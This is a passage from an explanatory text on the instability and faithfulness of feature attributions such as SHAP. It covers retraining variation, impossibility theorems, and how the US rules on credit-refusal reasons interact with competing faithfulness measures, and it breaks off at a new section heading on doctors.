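Some of the variation can come from the explanation method. Common versions of SHAP estimate their values by random sampling, so two runs can differ even when the model and the input are the same (*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, 2026). Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) measured this effect in *The Attribution Impossibility*, using breast-cancer data with 30 features. They called a pair of features unstable if its less common order appeared in more than 10% of runs. When they ran SHAP 20 times on one network,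 11% of pairs were unstable, compared with 87% across 20 separately trained networks. Most of the variation therefore came from real differences between the networks.

### Why a ranking cannot be faithful, stable and complete

Caraker and colleagues argue that a better explanation method could not remove this variation. They consider rankings of features by overall importance, which for SHAP is the average size of a feature's SHAP values over many inputs. They call a ranking faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model's attribution for the first is larger. A ranking is stable if it is the same for every model, and complete if it contains no ties.

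The proof needs only two features. Suppose that training can produce a model that relies more on income and an equally accurate model that relies more on tax. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is stable, it puts income first for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the model that relies more on tax. So no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

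Caraker and colleagues' impossibility theorem depends almost entirely on the assumption that training can produce both models, which they call the Rashomon property. In an appendix that compares the theorem with Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, they concede that their strict definition of stability makes the impossibility trivial. It is harder to determine when the assumption is true.

They prove that such models exist when two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the statistics of the data unchanged. Swapping the features' roles in any model that relies more on one of them produces an equally accurate model that relies more on the other. They also argue that random training will produce both models, but acknowledge that one step of this argument is informal.

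How unequal can two attributions become? For boosted trees, the kind of model that XGBoost builds, Caraker and colleagues derived a formula. Boosting trains a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the trees before it. If two features carry much the same information, the one that the first tree happens to use gets the credit for what they share, and later trees find little left for the other. The ratio of their attributions is

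$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the features and $1-\rho^2$ is the share of one feature's variance that the other cannot predict. For $\rho = 0.7$ the ratio is 1/(1 − 0.49), or 1.96, so the luckier feature gets about twice as much credit. For $\rho = 0.9$ it is 1/(1 − 0.81), or 5.26.

Caraker and colleagues then trained boosted trees on artificial data and counted how often the trees used each feature.

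| Ratio between the two features | $\rho$ = 0.7 | $\rho$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.96 | 5.26 |
| Trees with a single split | 1.42 | 1.99 |
| Trees three levels deep | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Trees six levels deep | 1.74 | 1.90 |

At high correlation the formula greatly overstates the imbalance. A corrected version, which accounts for one split capturing only part of a feature's information, fits the trees with a single split well. For trees with three levels, the ratio hardly depends on the correlation.

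Caraker and colleagues checked their main proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The check shows that the ratio follows from its assumptions, but not that real boosted trees satisfy them. One assumption is that a feature's attribution is proportional to how often the trees use it. In their measurements, the supposedly constant proportion varied by about 35% for trees with a single split and 66% for trees six levels deep. The conflict between faithfulness, stability and completeness in rankings doesn't depend on this assumption.

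### How often rankings change

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets and examined pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a pair as unstable if at least three of the 20 models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the rest. At least one pair was unstable in 52 of the datasets (68%). The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

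The 68% is the share of surveyed datasets in which at least one correlated pair of features was unstable, wherever the pair stood in the ranking. Datasets with more features have more pairs, so they are more likely to be counted. The paper's introduction instead describes the figure as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes.

Caraker and colleagues also call the figure a conservative lower bound, because 20 models are too few to detect many unstable pairs. They put the chance of detecting a pair exactly at the 10% threshold at about 60% in some passages and 32% in others, and 32% is correct. But the test can also wrongly flag a pair as unstable. If the less common order has a true rate of only 5%, the pair still has a 7.5% chance of being flagged. With 30 such pairs that varied independently, the chance of flagging at least one would be 90%. The true share of datasets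 with an unstable pair could therefore be either higher or lower than 68%.

Correlated inputs can keep a stable order when their importance clearly differs. In the breast-cancer data, a measure of the cell nuclei's perimeter and a measure of their area have a correlation of 0.98 and almost the same importance. Their order differed in 48% of comparisons between XGBoost models. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and its order differed in 2% of comparisons. In records of 32,581 loans from the American lender Lending Club, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, and the dataset had no unstable pairs.

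It is unclear how much correlated inputs must differ in importance for their order to stay the same. Caraker and colleagues ran two simulations in which the inputs had a correlation of 0.9 and true effects that differed by 0.2. The order changed 48% of the time in one simulation and never changed in the other.

The instability also depends on what changes between training runs. In the main breast-cancer experiment, each model used a different split of the data into training and test sets, and 162 of 435 pairs were unstable. The number fell to 102 when all the models shared the same split. With XGBoost's random sampling of rows and columns turned off, 50 models with different random seeds gave identical rankings. A bank that trained this way would get a different ranking only if it changed the data or the settings. When Caraker and colleagues gave each of 50 models a different 80% of the training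 data and kept everything else fixed, 45 pairs were unstable.

### Averaging over about 25 models

Since a ranking cannot have all three properties, Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains about 25 models and averages each feature's SHAP importance across them. Unlike SmoothGrad, DASH does not alter the inputs.

Suppose half of the bank's training runs produced the weights (0.1, 0) and half produced (0, 0.25). For the applicant who earns 30,000 euros, income and tax would each contribute an average of 1.5 points, so they would tie. In practice the averages are rarely exactly equal, so the ranking relies on a statistical test. Two features count as tied if the average gap between them is less than about twice its standard error.

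On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging across 25 models reduced the rate at which correlated features swapped places in the ranking from 18.7% to 3.7%. Recalculating SHAP on resampled data for a single model made no difference, because the model stayed the same. But averaging discards information about the individual models. If five features are tied, the ranking no longer shows which of the 120 possible orders each model follows.

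The number of models needed to put two features in the right order 95% of the time is

$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average gap in importance between the features, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that gap from one model to the next. A pilot run of five models can give rough estimates of both. Twenty-five models are enough if the gap is at least a third of its standard deviation. If the features are interchangeable, $\Delta$ is zero and adding more models will not separate them.

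For perimeter and area in the breast-cancer data, the gap is only about 0.15 standard deviations, so the formula gives 2.71/0.15², or about 120 models. With averages of 25 models, the order still changed 29.8% of the time. Caraker and colleagues report that it never changed with averages of 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so they probably had just one such average and nothing to compare it with. By the reasoning behind the formula, an average of 50 models would get the order wrong about 14% of the time.

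### One deployed model or many possible ones

Whether a tie is better than a definite ranking depends on what the reader wants to know. Caraker and colleagues distinguish between explaining one model and explaining what models of that kind tend to learn, and acknowledge that a single deployed model can have a perfectly reproducible ranking. An auditor who asks whether the bank's model uses tax should therefore examine that model. If its weights are (0, 0.25), it uses only tax. Another training run might have produced (0.1, 0), but reporting a tie between income and tax would still misdescribe the model that decides who gets a loan.

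Caraker and colleagues claim that using SHAP on a single model to check whether it relies on a stand-in for a protected trait, such as a postcode that reveals race, is no better than a coin toss. This is true if an auditor trains a fresh copy of a bank's model, or judges the bank's whole training procedure from one example, but not if the auditor examines the deployed model itself. If one training run produces a model that relies mainly on postcode and another produces one that relies mainly on income, two auditors who each examine one of them can reach opposite conclusions and both be right. Averaging SHAP results across 25 models could even hide the problem, because a deployed model that relies heavily on postcode would have little effect on the average if the other 24 didn't.

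A medical researcher, by contrast, may want to know which features of a tumour matter. If perimeter outranks area in one model but not in the next, the ranking reflects an accident of training and is weak evidence about tumours, so it is more accurate to report the two features as tied.

A refused applicant who plans to reapply next year may need both kinds of explanation, one for why the deployed model refused her and one for which reasons are likely to still apply after the model is retrained.

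### Choices that averaging leaves unchanged

Averaging over 25 XGBoost models removes random variation from training but keeps whatever those models have in common. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that a tree-based model and a linear model can classify a person identically and still imply that different changes would alter the decision. A researcher who wants to learn about the world would therefore have to check whether a ranking also holds for other kinds of model.

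The way a model measures similarity can matter too. In *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation*, Amoroso, Caruso and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise Alzheimer's disease or autism from brain recordings. They represented each person by a table of correlations between parts of the brain, or between electrodes on the scalp. The classifiers compared people by the distance between their tables. One version calculated this distance from the squared differences between individual entries (Frobenius distance), and the other from the overall patterns that distinguish the two tables (trace distance).

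To explain a classifier, Amoroso and colleagues suppressed one brain area or electrode at a time and measured how much its decision score changed. They ranked the areas or electrodes by the size of this change, and separately by how much the change differed between patients and healthy people. The table's last two columns show the rank correlation between the results for the two distances, where 1 means the order is the same.

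| Recording and condition | AUC, Frobenius and trace | Agreement on importance | Agreement on group differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural MRI, Alzheimer's | 0.825 and 0.826 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Functional MRI, autism | 0.709 and 0.718 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| EEG, Alzheimer's | 0.698 and 0.688 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The two structural MRI classifiers were almost equally good at recognising Alzheimer's disease, but they would give a neurologist quite different lists of the brain areas that mattered more in patients. The EEG figures are less certain because they come from only 65 people and 19 electrodes.

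Unlike the bank's three formulas, these classifiers sometimes made different predictions. They gave the same label to 95.3% of people in the structural MRI data and 86.7% in the functional MRI data. Some of the disagreement between their explanations may therefore reflect different predictions. The study shows that equal performance doesn't guarantee similar explanations, but it doesn't isolate cases in which the predictions are identical, whereas Apicella and colleagues did.

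### Overall rankings and individual explanations

The rankings in Caraker and colleagues' theorem are global, but a refused applicant receives a local explanation. They argue that local attributions are, on average, at least as unstable as global ones. A feature's global importance is an average over many people, so some of the variation between models cancels out. It is a standard statistical result that the variance of that average across models can't exceed the average variance for individuals.

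They conclude that if a global ranking often changes, individual rankings must change at least as often on average. This conclusion also requires the gap between two features to be about the same for everyone. Suppose debt outweighs missed payments by 10 points for half of the bank's applicants, and the reverse is true for the other half. Retraining shifts each of these gaps by about one point. Every applicant's ranking then stays the same after retraining, but the global gap is close to zero, so the global ranking can change from one model to the next.

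Even so, Caraker and colleagues found large changes in local explanations. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants had a different main reason for refusal depending on which of 25 models the bank used. This is a practical problem where the law requires lenders to give their main reasons.

They also trained 50 models to classify posts from internet newsgroups. Only two pairs of words passed the 10% threshold for instability, but in 60% of posts the most important word was unstable. A largely stable global ranking is therefore weak evidence that the explanation of a single output is stable.

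### Correct attributions that answer a different question

Attributions can also mislead when nobody retrains the model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what a user can learn from a model's attributions about how its output responds to small changes to a particular input, such as whether raising a certain feature would raise the score.

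Their theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as SHAP and integrated gradients do. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline, which SHAP calls local accuracy. (Caraker and colleagues use "complete" to mean that a ranking has no ties.) Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

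Two models with a single feature are enough to show the difficulty:

$$f(x) = x \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2.$$

With a baseline of $x = 0$ and an input of $x = 1$, the output of both models goes from 0 to 1, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both. But the slope at the input is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, so raising $x$ slightly raises the output of $f$ and lowers that of $g$. A user who sees only the attribution can't tell which will happen.

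Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for flexible models, including neural networks of reasonable size, however the model behaves near an input, its behaviour further away can give the attribution any value. So no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee better results than guessing. If a rule is right at least 70% of the time for every model whose output rises, it is right at most 30% of the time for some models whose output falls.

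This is a worst case, and the models people train in practice might be easier to interpret. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained 10 networks on each of eight datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but no method was much better than guessing on images. For small enough changes, the gradient is provably reliable at detecting whether the output responds to a feature.

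SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity, so Caraker and colleagues are wrong to describe this theorem as a proof that the two cannot coexist. The two impossibility results also concern different problems. After retraining, a ranking can be wrong because the model has changed. In the example with $f$ and $g$, the attribution correctly describes the difference from the baseline, but the user wanted to know about a small change at the input.

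Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions by changing the input and running the model many times. The question must then specify which inputs change. If an applicant's income rises by 10,000 euros while her tax stays the same, the bank's three formulas add 1, 0 and 3 points to her score. If her tax also rises by 4,000 euros, as it would in reality, all three add 1 point.

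## Reasons for refusing credit, and measures of faithfulness that disagree

Since the 1970s, long before they used machine learning, lenders in the United States have had to tell applicants why they were refused credit. A refusal letter has room for only a few reasons, and the law requires them to be the real ones. Researchers have several measures for checking whether they are, but different reasons can score best on different measures, even for the same applicant and model.

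### What a refusal letter must contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. An applicant who is turned down has a right to a statement of the specific reasons. Lawyers call the letter refusing credit an adverse action notice. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that Regulation B, which implements the Act, does not let a lender say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

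Congress had two purposes in requiring lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, according to a 1976 Senate report quoted in a court decision on Justia. A statement of reasons would let people correct mistakes when the lender had relied on wrong information, and having to explain themselves was expected to make lenders discriminate less. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that the second purpose fails if the stated reasons are unfaithful, because a lender could then give a harmless reason for a refusal that was really about a protected characteristic.

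A lender must disclose the "principal reasons" for refusing credit, according to *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the regulation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency. The number of reasons isn't fixed, but the bureau thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. If the age of an applicant's car counted against him, the lender must tell him, even if he can't see what his car has to do with repaying a loan. An appendix to the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, also requires precise wording. A lender that looks only at references from banks must write "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references".

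However, the letter doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The law therefore requires a rationale, meaning a list of factors without numbers.

It also lets lenders choose how they pick the factors. The official interpretation gives two examples for scoring systems. A lender may name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The two methods can lead to different factors. Suppose a scorecard awards points for low debt and for a long credit history.

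| | Points for debt | Points for credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 10 | 15 |
| Average of those who just passed | 20 | 22 |
| Average of all applicants | 24 | 32 |

Compared with those who just passed, she is 10 points short on debt and 7 on credit history, so debt is the main reason. Compared with everyone, she is 14 points short on debt and 17 on credit history, so credit history is the main reason. A letter giving either reason would follow one of the bureau's own examples.

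Both methods also assume that each factor has its own points. In a complex model, the effect of debt may depend on everything else in the file, so debt has no separate points and the lender needs an explanation method to divide the score among the factors.

### The rules on complex models in late 2026

The CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. The CFPB (2023) then addressed lenders who use AI and tick a reason on a sample form that isn't their real reason. The bureau withdrew both documents, along with dozens of others, on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau argued that guidance which goes beyond the law is unlawful, and that it should reissue lawful guidance only where this reduces the burden on companies.

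The duty to give reasons remains, because it comes from the Act and the regulation. Shanklin and colleagues note that the official interpretation was also unaffected. In April 2026 the bureau published a rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, under which a lending policy could count as discriminatory because of its results alone, but the rule left the notices in place. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a lawsuit filed in October against three of the bureau's changes to the regulation, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons.

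So a lender with a complex model has the same obligation as before but less official advice on how to meet it. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports a similar complaint about the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The campaign group Better Markets says the office's new AI framework does not deal with models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. Colorado is going further than federal law. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan. That will help people find errors, but it won't tell them which data mattered.

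### Three measures and one refusal

Suppose a lender's model adds up the case for refusing someone and refuses anyone who scores above 0.5. The score is

$$s = 0.6\cdot\max(A, B) + 0.4\cdot C,$$

where $A$ is 1 if the applicant has defaulted on a loan, $B$ is 1 if a court has ordered her to pay a debt, and $C$ is 1 if she has lived at her address for less than a year. Otherwise each is 0. Either of the first two adds 0.6, and having both adds no more than having one. This applicant has all three, so her score is 1.

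DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for rationales in 2020. Sufficiency tests whether the named features are enough to support the output by themselves, and comprehensiveness tests whether the output depends on them:

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $R$ is the set of named features, $x^{R}$ is the input with only those features kept, and $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input with them deleted. A good rationale has low sufficiency, because the score hardly falls when the other features are deleted, and high comprehensiveness. In this example, deleting a feature means setting it to 0. $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable, so the table omits duplicate rows.

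| Reasons in the letter | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0.4 | 0 |
| $C$ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| $A$ and $C$ | 0 | 0.4 |

If the letter gives one reason, the default does better on sufficiency and the short residence does better on comprehensiveness. The default supports more of the score by itself, but deleting it changes nothing because the court order still adds the same 0.6. The two measures also disagree if the letter gives two reasons. The default and the short residence do better on sufficiency because together they produce the full score, while the default and the court order do better on comprehensiveness.

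The third measure, infidelity, is for feature attributions. Yeh and colleagues defined it as the average squared error when someone uses the attributions to predict how the score will change:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of attributions, $I$ is a change to the input, and $\phi^\top I$ is the change in score that the attributions predict. A lower value of the measure is better. The user has to choose which changes to average over, and that choice can determine which method scores best. With an applicant who has none of the three problems as the baseline, SHAP attributes 0.3 to $A$, 0.3 to $B$ and 0.4 to $C$. A simpler method deletes one feature at a time and reports the fall in score, which gives 0 for $A$, 0 for $B$ and 0.4 for $C$.

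| Attributions to $A$, $B$ and $C$ | Infidelity, deleting one feature at a time | Infidelity, deleting every possible group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 (SHAP) | 0.06 | 0.051 |
| 0, 0, 0.4 | 0 | 0.103 |

The simpler method is perfect for single deletions but wrong by 0.6 whenever $A$ and $B$ go together, which SHAP predicts exactly.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that the three measures can conflict in general, using a score that depends on four features and never falls when one is added. Deleting the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. An explanation that assigns exactly these values to the features has an infidelity of 0. But when they compared the two highest-ranked features from this explanation with those from two others, this explanation came last on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

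### Three choices in every measure

Shanklin and colleagues wrote eight measures of faithfulness in the same form to find out where they differ:

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big].$$

Here $e$ is the explanation and $\omega$ is a comparison between the original input and an altered one. The designer of a measure chooses which comparisons to make ($\nu$), what counts as a favourable response from the model ($\ell$), and how to combine the results into one number ($\mathcal{A}$). Five of the eight measures have this form.

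| Measure | Comparisons | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Inputs altered in ways the user specifies | The score changes as the attributions predict | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features, all of one size, replaced by baseline values | Larger falls go with larger total attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Named features deleted | The score falls | Only one comparison |
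| Sufficiency | Everything else deleted | The score stays high | Only one comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) | Top-ranked features altered, a few more at each step | The score falls quickly | Mean |

They argue from this that the requirement of faithfulness is incompletely specified. An explanation has to describe the model accurately, but no one can measure its accuracy without first settling what it claims. A letter that gives "default" as the reason might mean that the refusal depended on the default, or that the default was enough to support it. For the applicant above, the first claim is false, since the court order would have had the same effect, but the second is true, because the default alone scores 0.6, over the limit.

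Shanklin and colleagues rule out two other possible sources of disagreement. One is that researchers have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, as people do about fairness. They reject this because all eight measures use the model's scores to evaluate an explanation. The other is that researchers agree on what to measure, and their methods differ only in how precisely they estimate it. They reject this because the formulas define different quantities, which would differ even if calculated perfectly.

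Shanklin and colleagues' case against the second is convincing, and the example with $A$, $B$ and $C$ supports it, since every number in it is exact. Their case against the first is weaker. The shared form only admits measures that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs, so the measures that fit it naturally agree on that standard. Someone could instead hold that an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal calculation uses the named features, and a test of that would not fit the form. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales that researchers test by changing inputs, and it is best read with that limit.

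If they are right, a lender should ask what it is claiming in its letter and choose the measure that tests that claim, rather than ask which measure is correct. They think three things can help settle this: the kind of explanation and what it is about, the rules that govern it, and the purposes it serves.

### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022 and the bank later sought to patent. The procedure first groups related features into factors that a lender can name in a letter. For example, it might combine several measures of credit history into one factor. It then uses a version of SHAP, with an approved reference profile as the baseline, and names the factors with the largest attributions.

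The procedure uses the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the odds (the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment). A drop of 3 in the log-odds divides the odds of default by about 20, and a drop of 4 divides them by about 55.

The procedure produces letters and was not designed as a measure of faithfulness, but it implies one. For letters of a fixed length, Shanklin and colleagues prove that it ranks them in exactly the same order as the correlation

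$$\text{corr}\big(F(D),\ n(D)\big).$$

Here $D$ is a random group of factors changed from the applicant's values to the reference's, $F(D)$ is how far the score then falls, and $n(D)$ is the number of factors in $D$ that the letter names. The correlation is high if the score tends to fall most when $D$ contains many of the named factors. Some groups come up more often than others; with four factors, a particular group of one or three is twice as likely as a particular pair. The choice of reference profile and the treatment of factors that act together both need justification.

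The legal setting helps a good deal in choosing the reference. A refusal letter explains why the lender said no instead of yes, so the applicant should be compared with the standard for approval. The first of the bureau's two example methods does this by using people at or just above the pass mark. This also suits the letter's purpose, since an applicant who wants to qualify needs to know where she fell short, and a comparison with someone far above the pass mark is less useful for that. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a reference near the pass mark, but the example in its paper uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each input.

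Even among references close to the pass mark, the choice of reference can change the reason given for a refusal. The refused applicant had two missed payments and a debt of 10,000 euros, and scored 40 points against a pass mark of 50. Under the same formula, a customer with two missed payments and a debt of 8,000 euros scores exactly 50. Compared with him, her only problem is debt. A customer who also owes 10,000 euros but has missed only one payment scores 60, and compared with him, her only problem is the second missed payment. The bureau's example reduces this freedom of choice by averaging over everyone near the pass mark.

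The setting doesn't determine how to treat factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments raise them by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. The procedure splits the 4 equally between the first two factors, so a letter limited to two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the omitted factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the lender had the wrong figure for the applicant's use of credit, she would have no reason to check it.

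Splitting the joint effect avoids counting the same 4 points twice. It also makes sense if "principal reasons" means the factors responsible for the largest shares of the difference, but the regulation doesn't specify that meaning. Lenders don't have to explain in the letter how a factor counted, so the rules give no guidance on dividing a joint effect.

Ranking factors by what happens when each is corrected alone isn't a general solution either. Shanklin and colleagues point to penalties that apply if either of two factors is bad, where correcting one leaves the penalty in place and both appear harmless. The default and the court order are an example. The split also fails for that applicant. It would give the short residence 0.4 and the other two 0.3 each, so a letter with two reasons would name the short residence and, say, the default. If she corrected both, her score would still be 0.6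 and the lender would refuse her again. To get below 0.5, she would have to clear both the default and the court order, and comprehensiveness is the measure that ranks this pair higher.

Comprehensiveness is therefore probably the better measure for refusal letters meant to help people qualify, but it is worse at exposing discrimination. Suppose $A$ recorded the applicant's marital status, which the Act protects, and $B$ some ordinary factor that was also present. Deleting $A$ would change nothing, so as a single reason it would score 0 on comprehensiveness, and a lender could leave it out of the letter. Sufficiency would rank it above the short residence. Congress's two purposes can therefore favour different measures.

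With such a small model, the lender could list all three factors and stay within the suggested limit of four, but with hundreds of inputs it has to choose which to list. Shanklin and colleagues consider only refusals in which no person intervened, and they leave two of their three choices, the favourable response and the way of combining results, for later work. They therefore show how to argue for or against a measure for refusal letters without settling on one.

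### Inputs that no applicant could have

Deleting features causes a further problem for most of these measures, because the altered input may be unlike anything in the model's training data. If a program blacks out the most important pixels of a photograph and the score falls, the measure can't show whether it fell because the picture lost the evidence for its label or because the network wasn't trained on photographs full of black dots.

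The bank that scored income and the tax on it had three formulas that gave every real applicant the same score. The applicant who earned 30,000 euros and paid 12,000 in tax got 3. If a program deletes her income but leaves her tax, it creates an applicant who earns nothing and pays 12,000 euros in tax. The three formulas score this applicant 0, 3 and −6, so the comprehensiveness of "income" as the reason is 3, 0 or 9. Each value is correct for its formula, but it depends on the score the formula gives to someone who can't exist.

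Replacing a feature with a more typical value than zero helps only partly. An average income combined with someone else's tax bill may still be impossible, and there are many possible replacements. For photographs, researchers have used black, the average colour, random colours and blurred copies, often without saying why.

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to deal with the problem of unfamiliar inputs. They make a saliency map for every training image, replace the pixels that the maps rank highest, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on such images, a fall in its accuracy should mean that the replaced pixels carried information. They found that several popular saliency methods identified important pixels no better than random choice.

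Retraining has drawbacks, some of which Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) list in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* to explain why they left out ROAR. It takes a lot of computing, and it can only assess an explanation method as a whole, not a single map, so it couldn't check one applicant's letter. It also tests a different model from the one that needs explaining. For the bank's formula that uses only income, an explanation that names income is completely faithful. But if the bank removes income and retrains, the new model can use tax instead and predict just as well. Since accuracy doesn't fall, ROAR would count the faithful explanation as a failure. It measures whether the data contain the same information elsewhere, which is useful but different from faithfulness to the original model.

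Another approach uses only real cases and deletes no features. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, treat an explanation as a property that other inputs may share. If a lender refuses someone because of a default, their measure is the share of other applicants with a default whom the model also refused. If it refused 80 out of 100, the explanation scores 0.8. They call this measure sufficiency, but it is different from the sufficiency measure that keeps some features and deletes the rest. Their other measure, consistency, is the share of people with the same explanation who get the same decision.

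This measure avoids impossible applicants, but its result depends on who applies. Dasgupta and colleagues accept this and say that faithfulness may need to be measured again whenever a system is put to a new use. Their example is a program that recognises animals, whose explanations could ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. Likewise, a lender's explanations might become less faithful when it moves into a new region, even if its model stays the same.

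Consistency can also be high for a bad reason. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent, because its attributions add up to the score apart from a constant, so two people with the same attributions must have the same score. A letter that copied the applicant's entire file would also be perfectly consistent, because no two files are alike. Dasgupta and colleagues show that nobody can verify faithfulness by measuring consistency unless the explanations are short enough for many people to share them.

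### Methods that disagree, and measures too unreliable to choose between them

People who build models encounter these disagreements at work. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists about what counts as disagreement between two explanations. They used the answers to build measures of whether two explanations have the same top features, in the same order and with the same direction of influence. They compared six explanation methods on four real datasets and found frequent disagreement. In an online study, they gave data scientists conflicting explanations of the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. The participants had no principled way to decide and often used rules of thumb.

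One solution is to score each explanation for faithfulness and keep the better one, if the scores are dependable enough. Tomsett and colleagues tested whether they are, using checks from psychology, where researchers need to know whether a questionnaire gives consistent results before they draw conclusions from it. In their analogy, the network is the person taking the tests, each explanation method is a test, and each image is an examiner who gives all the tests.

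They trained a network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where it classified 86% of the test images correctly. They made maps with four explanation methods, including gradient × input and a version of SHAP, and added an edge detector that does not use the network. They scored the maps with AOPC, replacing either the most relevant or the least relevant pixels first, and with the correlation between each pixel's importance and the effect of changing it. They replaced pixels with the average colour in one version and with random colours in the other.

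One check was whether a measure ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next. The statistic for this is Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance would produce. It is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Another check was whether different measures give high scores to the same maps, as they should if they measure the same thing.

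Tomsett and colleagues found that the scores varied widely and depended on details such as how the program replaced the pixels. For individual maps, the measures could be statistically unreliable. They also concluded that the measures did not capture the same notion of faithfulness. They tested only one network and one set of small images, so the problem may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

A faithfulness measure that is unreliable on single images may still rank explanation methods dependably when a researcher averages its scores over thousands of photographs. Averaging doesn't help a lender who has to explain why one person was refused, because the method that does best overall may not give the most faithful explanation of that decision.

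### Whether better tests could find the right measure

Many researchers take such results as a reason to improve the measures. On this view, faithfulness is like temperature before there were good thermometers. The measures disagree because some of them are bad, as some early thermometers were, and careful testing will show which to keep.

MetaQuantus (2023), a program by Hedström and colleagues, is the best-developed attempt to test the measures themselves. Nobody knows the correct explanation of a network's output for a photograph, so the program checks for two properties that any good measure should have. Its scores should hardly move after a trivial change to the image or the network, because a measure that reacts to such changes is picking up noise. The scores should also respond to a change drastic enough to disrupt the explanations. If they don't, the measure doesn't depend on the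 explanations at all. The results can also help researchers choose settings, such as the replacement for deleted pixels that gives the steadiest scores.

A test for noise is useful for the kind of problem that Tomsett and colleagues found. If two versions of AOPC disagree because one of them replaces removed pixels with random colours, the test may well show which version to trust. Thinking about the purpose of the explanation would not reveal this.

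Testing reliability can't settle the disagreement about the default and the short residence. The two measures contain no noise, and both change when the letter names different factors. They could pass every test of reliability and still give different reasons, because they test different claims. More generally, Shanklin and colleagues point out that knowing how reliably a measure captures something doesn't establish that it captures the right thing, and Tomsett and colleagues also recognise that a reliable measure need not be valid.

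When the measures disagree, a lender can often find out why by repeating the calculation with more samples and with several reasonable replacements for the deleted features. Disagreement caused by random sampling will shrink as the number of samples increases, and disagreement caused by the choice of replacement will change when the replacement does. If the default still scores better on sufficiency and the short residence still scores better on comprehensiveness, the lender has to decide whether to tell the applicant in its letter what was enough to refuse her or what she would have to change.

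## Doctors who see an explanation with the AI's advice

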